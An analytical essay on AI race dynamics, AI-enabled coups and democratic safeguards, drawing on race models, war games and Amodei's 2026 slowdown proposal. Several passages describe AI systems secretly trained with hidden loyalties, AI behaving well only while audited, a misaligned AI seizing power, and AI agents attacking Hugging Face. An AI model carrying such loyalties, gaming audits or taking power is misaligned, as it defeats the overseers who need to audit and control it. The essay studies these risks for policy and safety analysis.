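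The objection may not apply to much more powerful AI. A government that bought facial recognition still depended on officers, judges and soldiers, and in a democracy many of them would refuse to act against the law.

### When AI can replace the people who might refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it within hours. If he had sent drones that obeyed only him instead of soldiers, they might have prevented the vote.

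Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how AI could remove this check, a danger that Amodei also sees. Plotters have always needed officials and workers as well as soldiers, and the fear that these people will refuse, warn others or work slowly probably deters many coups. With AI in their place, a very small group or even one person could stage a coup, including in an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this might happen:

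- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of government replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader alone. Nobody has to hide anything, because each replacement can look like an ordinary way to save money or lives.
- **Hidden loyalties.** People who develop an AI secretly train it to serve them. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup after the army has deployed them. If AI helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
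- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking, persuasion and designing weapons. They use it to gain power gradually until they can take over.

The drop in police hiring in China is a small example of AI reducing the need for people who might refuse orders. An army that could do without soldiers would be a much bigger change. If Jeffrey Ding is right that armed forces take decades to absorb a new technology, a president would need a long time to replace soldiers, and the public would see it happening. Exclusive access to the best AI models could come much sooner, because companies already use their best models internally before releasing them, and hacking and planning don't require robots.

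All three kinds of coup require AI that does what its controllers want, so the danger arises mainly in futures where humans keep control of AI. It therefore lowers *vD*. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that a coup attempt would also raise *m*, the chance of loss of control, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use other people to monitor it. A misaligned AI might then take power for itself.

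### Safeguards and their difficulties

To prevent a leader from building a loyal army of machines, Davidson and colleagues want governments to set rules for their own use of AI. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse, so that a system would refuse to help with a coup no matter who gave the order. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would make it harder for one person to control all of them.

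The AI would still have to recognise an unlawful order, and people who seize power usually claim that the law is on their side. Yoon relied on a president's constitutional power to declare martial law. An AI that refused orders too readily could fail its own country's soldiers in a real war, but if it always deferred to the president's lawyers, it would offer no protection against a president's unlawful orders. Governments may also resist buying AI that can refuse their orders. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over much narrower restrictions, on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

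Davidson and colleagues recommend that experts audit AI systems for hidden loyalties before anyone relies on them. Auditors would need to see how a system was trained as well as how it behaves, because an AI with a secret loyalty would try to behave well during the audit, and some models can already detect when they are being tested. No auditor can yet promise to find a loyalty that a skilled developer has tried to hide, so letting one company supply all of an army's AI would be risky even if its systems had passed every test.

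The remedy for exclusive access is to share the most capable systems with several groups that can check one another. If Congress and the courts had AI as good as the president's, they could use it to look for abuses. Some of the limits Amodei wants democracies to accept, such as having other branches of government oversee drone armies, have a similar purpose.

Sharing the best model conflicts with the aim of staying ahead of China. Keeping it inside one company could lengthen the American lead, but it would give the company's managers the kind of exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Giving the model to a few trusted American institutions would be much safer than publishing it, though each extra copy would give spies another target.

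### How strong America's limits are now

These safeguards would need a legislature and courts willing to enforce them against a president. In the United States, limits on the president weakened in 2025, for reasons that had little to do with AI.

V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes a Liberal Democracy Index that runs from 0 to 1. The index combines the fairness of elections and the freedoms they depend on with limits on the government, such as independent courts, an effective legislature and civil liberties. Specialists on each country score the details, usually at least five per question. The United States fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025. V-Dem gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the 2025 score, so even the top of that range would mean a large fall. It was the country's biggest one-year drop in data going back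 to 1789, and only 36 of the 25,464 yearly scores in the dataset followed a larger one-year drop.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that Congress accounted for much of the change. Its score for restraining the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in more than a century. Nord and colleagues think the Republican majority gave up much of its power over spending and oversight. The courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84. But when the Supreme Court ruled against Trump's tariffs, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues see this as a way around the court, though he could also say he had obeyed the ruling. A president might respond the same way to a court that banned one use of AI, by finding another law that seemed to permit something similar.

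The White House called V-Dem "an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to The Public's Radio's *Trump is dismantling democracy at unprecedented speed, global report finds*. The political scientists Little and Meng raised a more specific concern in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, which is that most evidence of a worldwide democratic decline comes from experts' opinions. They found little sign of a decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. Experts may have become gloomier while democracy stayed much the same, or governments may be weakening democracy in ways that are hard to count.

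In reply, *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* reports that experts who had worked for V-Dem were no more pessimistic about American democracy than other experts. This suggests V-Dem does not choose unusually pessimistic people, but it doesn't rule out a bias that most experts share. Both papers appeared before Trump's second term, so neither tests the 2025 score.

Other organisations also recorded a decline in 2025, but a much smaller one. Pew Research Center gives the scores side by side:

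| Index and scale | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.57 | 24% |
| Freedom House (0 to 100) | 84 | 81 | 4% |
| Economist Intelligence Unit (0 to 10) | 7.85 | 7.65 | 3% |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because each organisation measures different things on its own scale. V-Dem's fall is probably larger partly because its index gives so much weight to limits on the executive. Those limits matter more than most of what the other indices measure for judging whether a president could misuse AI. We can be fairly confident that American limits on power weakened, but much less confident about by how much.

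Elections held up better. V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so its 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote, which Nord and colleagues describe as free and fair. In a V-Dem statement, founding director Staffan Lindberg called the 2026 midterms "a critical test." Reuters reported in November that the Democrats had won them. V-Dem has not yet scored those elections, but the defeat of the president's party is good evidence that American voters can still punish a government they dislike.

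### How long a correction takes

Democracies have often recovered after a government weakened the limits on its power. Polish democracy declined under the government elected in 2015, which voters replaced in 2023. Brazilians elected Jair Bolsonaro in 2018 and voted him out four years later, and a court has since convicted him over an attempted coup. People in China have no election in which they could vote out the CCP. In a democracy, courts and a free press can also expose abuses before the next election and sometimes stop them.

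Recovery can be slow and incomplete. In 2025 Poland's democracy score was still lower than in 2015, because the new government found some of the damage hard to undo. Zambia's democracy improved for a time after the government changed in 2021, but has since declined. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries becoming less democratic and only 18 becoming more democratic.

Even when elections work, they may come too late. Trump returned to office in January 2025, almost two years before the next congressional election, and the Congress chosen in that election does not sit until January 2027. V-Dem's index had already fallen by 0.18 in the first of those years. If AI improves as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, a leader might gain overwhelming power between two elections. People who saw the danger would then have to rely on whatever laws, audits and rival AI systems were already in place.

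The best time to agree on safeguards is before anyone knows who will benefit from not having them. A president who expects to lose the next election has a reason to limit what the next president can do with AI. That reason is gone once someone controls a loyal army of machines, and nobody else could then force them to accept limits.

### How a race weakens the safeguards

Hurrying to beat a rival could leave a democracy with fewer safeguards. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower foreign armies would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country. A government in a race would develop such a system quickly and secretly, without public input. Legislators can't question officials about a project or set conditions on it if they don't know it exists. Developers would also have less time to work out how to make an AI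 accountable to courts and legislators. Katzke and Futerman think the best outcome might then be an "enlightened despotism", in which everyone else depended on the goodwill of the people in charge.

The US government could keep such a project secret from Congress even if, as they believe, it could hardly hide the project from China, because spies ignore the secrecy rules that members of Congress usually obey. During the Manhattan Project, Soviet spies obtained key information about the atomic bomb while most members of Congress didn't know what the project was for.

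A race need not exclude democratic oversight, though Katzke and Futerman say it necessarily would. Congress already has committees that review secret intelligence programmes, and it could create one for advanced AI with its own technical staff and the power to withhold funding. Such a committee would slow the work a little and increase the number of people who might leak secrets, so a government that believed it was only weeks ahead would be tempted to do without it.

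### What the risk of a seizure of power does to the calculation

In the earlier example, a controlled democratic future was worth 1 and a controlled authoritarian one 0.5, and the break-even risk was 4.4 percentage points. If there were a 50% chance that an American leader or company would use powerful AI to end democracy, and the result would be as bad as a Chinese-led future, *vD* would fall to 0.75, the average of 1 and 0.5. With the other numbers unchanged, the break-even risk would fall to about 2.9 points.

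The 50% is only an illustration, and we can't derive the real figure from V-Dem's scores. But on these assumptions, a democratic lead is still better than an authoritarian one as long as democracy has some chance of surviving. The assumption that the two dictatorships would be equally bad could be wrong in either direction. An American dictator with a long lead in AI might be harder to resist than a Chinese government with a short one, or might keep more of the country's old freedoms.

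The advance may change the chance that democracy fails. In this example, it raises the chance of an American lead from 70% to 80%. If a secret crash programme also raised the chance of a seizure of power from 50% to more than about 56%, the advance would do more harm than good, even if it did not make losing control of AI more likely.

Safeguards could add more value than the advance. With a 50% chance of a seizure of power, the advance raises the average value of a controlled future from 0.675 to 0.70. If the United States gave up the advance and instead used audits, shared access and tighter laws to cut that chance to 40%, the average would rise to 0.71.

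## How the belief that a rival must not win changes both sides

In the break-even formula, a low value for an authoritarian lead (*vA*) justifies taking more risk. But a developer who believes that a rival's victory would be terrible also has more reason to cut corners, and a rival who notices has more reason to do the same. Using this belief to justify a risk can therefore make the risk larger.

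### Two teams that can trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this process with a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level *c* between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

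A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success would be as bad as a disaster. If *vD* is 1, a democracy's enmity is 1 − *vA*, so the *vA* of 0.5 in the earlier worked example corresponds to an enmity of 0.5.

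Suppose two teams have μ at 1 and neither knows its own skill or the other's. Both start with complete safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point. With an enmity of 1, winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the team gains about 0.01. It also loses 0.005, because the chance of disaster rises by one point in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The cut is worthwhile, and the other team reasons the same way. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. A victory is then worth only half as much, so the gain from another cut no longer exceeds the loss.

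With an enmity of 0.5, the first cut in safety gains a team only 0.005, no more than it loses, so both teams keep complete safety. In general, each of *n* teams with enmity *e* chooses a safety level of μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.75, two teams each choose a safety level of about 0.67, and the chance of disaster is 33%.

The hostile teams do badly even by their own standards. At an enmity of 1, each can expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept complete safety. In the break-even formula, lowering *vA* from 0.5 to 0 raised the acceptable added danger from 4.4 to 10 percentage points. When both teams make the same change of belief in this race, the actual chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%.

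Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their method also works when the teams differ. If one team has an enmity of 1 and the other 0.5, the more hostile team chooses a safety level of about 0.68 and wins 60% of the time. The other team lowers its safety level from 1 to about 0.78, even though its attitude to its rival has not changed, because the more hostile team might cause a disaster if it wins. Greater hostility on one side therefore makes both teams less careful, and the overall chance of disaster is about 28%.

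### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own skill and teams that know everyone's. The table gives the chance of disaster calculated from their formulas, with μ still at 1.

| Number of teams | What each team knows | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Nobody's skill | 0% | 50% |
| Two | Its own skill | 56% | 67% |
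| Two | Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |
| Five | Nobody's skill | 60% | 80% |
| Five | Its own skill | 72% | 83% |
| Five | Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know how skilled they are, because they can see when a risk would help them. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When every team's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can be careful only up to the point where the second team would rather overtake it recklessly than let it win. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead in skill divided by the second team's enmity, which is how much that team fears the leader's victory. With a lead of 0.3, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.6 if the second team's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1.

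More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

The result about information is a weaker argument against inspections and other forms of openness than it seems, because it concerns only knowledge about teams' skill. In the model, no team can observe another's precautions or bargain over them, so the result does not cover an inspector who reports on a laboratory's safety work without revealing its progress. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

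In the model, a team willing to give up safety gets a higher score, so a race selects for recklessness as well as encouraging it. Rendall and colleagues worry that the same is true of real developers. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

There is a little evidence that people behave as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Their general willingness to take risks did not fully explain this. A simple game is weak evidence of how a laboratory or a government would behave. Still, the result raises a doubt about the argument that a long American lead would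 make AI safer, because the lead that allows American developers to be careful might make Chinese developers less careful.

### When racing becomes a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) argues that Armstrong's model leaves out the reasons countries invest in AI. In the paper's own model, two countries each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that reaches AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. When both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*.

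A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than *c*, mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable, as in the trust dilemma described earlier.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 40, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 15. A country that accelerates gains 12 but loses 15, so each would stay cautious if it expected the other to. Now suppose that both governments become convinced that coming second would be much worse, and lower *B* to 10. Accelerating then gains 18, so both do it, and each ends up 15 worse off than if both had stayed cautious. The technology is no more dangerous than before, and the countries race only because they now think losing would be worse.

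In this model, the danger is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that expects its rival to race gains nothing by holding back. A false report that China is racing would, if believed, lead to the same American decision as a true one. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if a second racing country added to the danger. That seems likely in practice, because either hurried project could go wrong.

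In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and countries earn smaller rewards from ordinary AI in the meantime. In the example with *B* at 10, racing has a net advantage of 3 points. If there is a 50% chance of AGI in each round, caution is stable only if it earns at least 3 more points per round from ordinary AI than a country would earn by racing alone. If the chance is 10%, an extra third of a point is enough. So when countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, the belief that AGI is very near makes restraint harder to sustain, even if the belief is mistaken.

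Sabotage may be a worse result than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. In its model, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but each side does best by sabotaging the other.

All these models treat each country as a single decision-maker and assume that the players agree about the danger, though American and Chinese leaders may not. The models can show that a change of belief is enough to start a race, but the numbers in the examples are not estimates of any real risk.

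### The war games

War games put people in the place of these simplified players. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about a race to build AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. The sessions took place between September 2020 and July 2024, and most had 8 to 12 players. Typically two teams played the American and Chinese governments and two played technology companies. In each turn, which represented two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to use its researchers, and it could keep either choice secret. A facilitator judged the results, and a roll of the dice usually settled whether the most advanced AI was safe.

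The teams tended to form an American bloc and a Chinese one. In "quite a few games", the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually with cyberattacks or conventional forces, and in a few games with nuclear weapons. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare, and players often broke them in secret. Companies told governments that safety was important and then neglected it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team accepted.

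Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that when China "won", the players had often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. Those playing China tended to prioritize aligned AI and were at least as careful as those playing the US government. The companies were less responsible than either. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and say they are strongly committed to Western values, but over the years they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western countries. They came to think that such guarantees, which reduce what Armstrong calls enmity, were critical for both sides, because a country that expected to lose its independence often started a war.

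These results are very weak evidence about China. Most of the players were young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, so the games show how such people imagine Chinese officials would act. The rules also favoured China by letting its government nationalise a company easily, while the American team had to overcome legal and political obstacles. The facilitators designed the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the study, and they filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 sessions.

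Some of the conflict also came from the facilitators' judgements. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris where the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. That may be a reasonable guess, but it came from the moderator rather than the players. The games are better evidence about the players, many of whom knew a lot about AI risk and still deployed dangerous systems when they thought a rival was close.

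### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The fear of losing is harder to justify if China is not trying to build superintelligence first. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that American actors had largely created the story of a race with China to superintelligence, and that there was little evidence of Beijing pursuing that goal. In 2018 he and Stephen Cave had warned that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it might discourage cooperation and start a real race.

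Americans have stated the goal more openly. China has announced nothing comparable to the congressional commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and the USCC report describes China's strategy as centred on deployment. A speaker in the podcast *China's Not the Problem. We Are* says American companies are betting enormous sums on AGI, while China is in "a different kind of race", or several at once. But he adds that China also wants better models and hopes to keep pace with its American competitors.

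China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips also supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument. A government that expected superintelligence within two years and believed the first country to build it would rule the rest should have bought every chip it could. Beijing chose to protect its own chip industry, which makes more sense if it expects the competition to last a decade or longer. The refusal is better evidence of when China's leaders expect AI to become decisive than of whether they want to win.

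The evidence on the other side comes mostly from Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step on the way to superintelligence. Victor Shih says that Xi Jinping wants to win too, and China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, though in AI generally rather than in superintelligence. Americans are also not the only ones to have used the language of a race. Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would "become the ruler of the world".

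China's lower spending on frontier AI is hard to interpret because the country has so few advanced chips. A country that wanted superintelligence but could not get the compute might also focus on efficient models and practical uses. A secret state project is possible too, although it would compete with Chinese companies for the same scarce chips.

Public evidence suggests that some Chinese companies are trying to build very advanced AI, and that their government supports AI in general but has not started a national crash programme to build superintelligence. China could still be only a few months behind. But if there is no such programme, the United States gains less by rushing than supporters of haste think, because it does not face an all-out effort that only greater speed could beat. Announcing a race might also persuade Beijing to start the crash programme that Americans fear.

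### Who benefits from the story

The story of a race with China is useful to companies that want to build AI quickly, because it lets them present a commercial project as patriotic and a rule that costs them money as help for China. These companies also talk about racing each other. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI staff to work 60 hours a week to win the race to AGI, in which Google's closest competitors are American.

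Opponents of regulation have argued in American debates about safety laws that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct", although he was worried about the dangers the laws were meant to address.

Whether the argument is correct depends on what the law requires. A law that stopped American development for several years could well put China ahead. But Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete proposals would barely reduce the American lead, and most people who want to pause AI want both countries to pause. Even Pause AI, which Scott Alexander calls the most extreme such organisation, mainly asks for a treaty that China would also sign. An objection to America stopping alone therefore doesn't apply to most of what safety advocates ask for.

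Anthropic's case for a democratic lead suits its business, but a company can profit from an argument and still be right. Anthropic has also supported some of the regulation that others oppose. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI when no federal law existed to replace their rules. The better test of whether someone is using China as an excuse is whether they would accept a safety rule that left the American lead almost unchanged.

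### The slowdown proposal of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposed a slowdown meant to preserve the American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the world's internet-connected equipment.

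In January he had thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable. He now argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models were "an almost endless gold mine of insight". An extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps:

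1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they are complying.

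According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei thought democracies could slow AI development only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, he thought, those projects could pull ahead, run the risks that American companies were avoiding, and become able to dominate democracies militarily.

Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but the average measured lead is about seven months, so American companies could give up their whole lead by slowing down and still gain less than a year. They might gain more if their unreleased models are further ahead than their products, if chip controls slow China down, or if Chinese developers mostly copy American advances and would therefore slow down too. Otherwise, a delay as long as Amodei wanted requires the third step, an understanding with Beijing.

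Some of the essay's evidence also fits its argument poorly. Amodei expected Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were carefully preventing, yet an American company's agents had carried out the attack that alarmed him, and he acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Bauschard saw another tension between Amodei's fear that AI will escape human control and his assumption, when writing about China, that it will obey the Chinese state. Both could happen, to different systems or at different times. Bauschard agreed that America could not just stop while China continued, and asked for a more exact account of which Chinese capability would be dangerous and how large an advantage it would have to be.

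Two rival executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably to the proposal, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Andrew Day's report for The American Conservative carried the headline *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*. Karpf agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but he noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he did not want the industry to police itself. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Altman and Musk had less of that interest, so their support is more informative, though they gave up nothing by responding favourably.

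Donald Trump rejected the idea. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes Trump posting repeatedly that week about who would win, and agrees with his instincts. Trump's opposition mattered because Amodei's second step required government support. Some of the agreements that would slow AI most are legally difficult for competing companies to make without it. The fear of a Chinese lead therefore limited how much slowing Amodei would propose and gave his opponents their reason to refuse even that.

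Beijing's reply invoked the Cold War. Its hostility is understandable, since the plan promised that America would slow down only as far as it could while staying ahead. To Beijing, that resembles a request to accept losing in return for a safer race. In Armstrong's model with public information, a leader can be more careful if it has a longer lead or if the follower has less to fear from its victory, and halving the follower's enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Amodei's plan relied mostly on the lead. Measures that lengthen it, such as tighter export controls, may also make Beijing more afraid of an American victory, which would offset some of the extra caution that a longer lead allows.

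The two governments had planned a dialogue on AI for September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Amodei's essay cited Bessent's view that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, did not expect a treaty, but urged both countries to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the pace of development. Such talks might encourage more caution than their modest agenda suggests, because in RAND's model each country's decision depends on what it expects the other to do.

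By December Amodei had published a second essay, which proposed federal laws on AI. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the proposals included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own development. Amodei wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules. He answered the objection about China by saying that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to hold China back, and he supported three bills for that purpose. Mowshowitz agreed with this answer but thought Anthropic's own safety standards were still woefully inadequate. He also argued that by racing to superintelligence to set a good example, Anthropic encourages its competitors to race as well.

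Trump's position softened a little in early November when, according to Reuters, he said he didn't mind "guardrails" as long as they did not leave America far behind China. Taken literally, that condition would allow most of what Amodei had asked for. But on November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".
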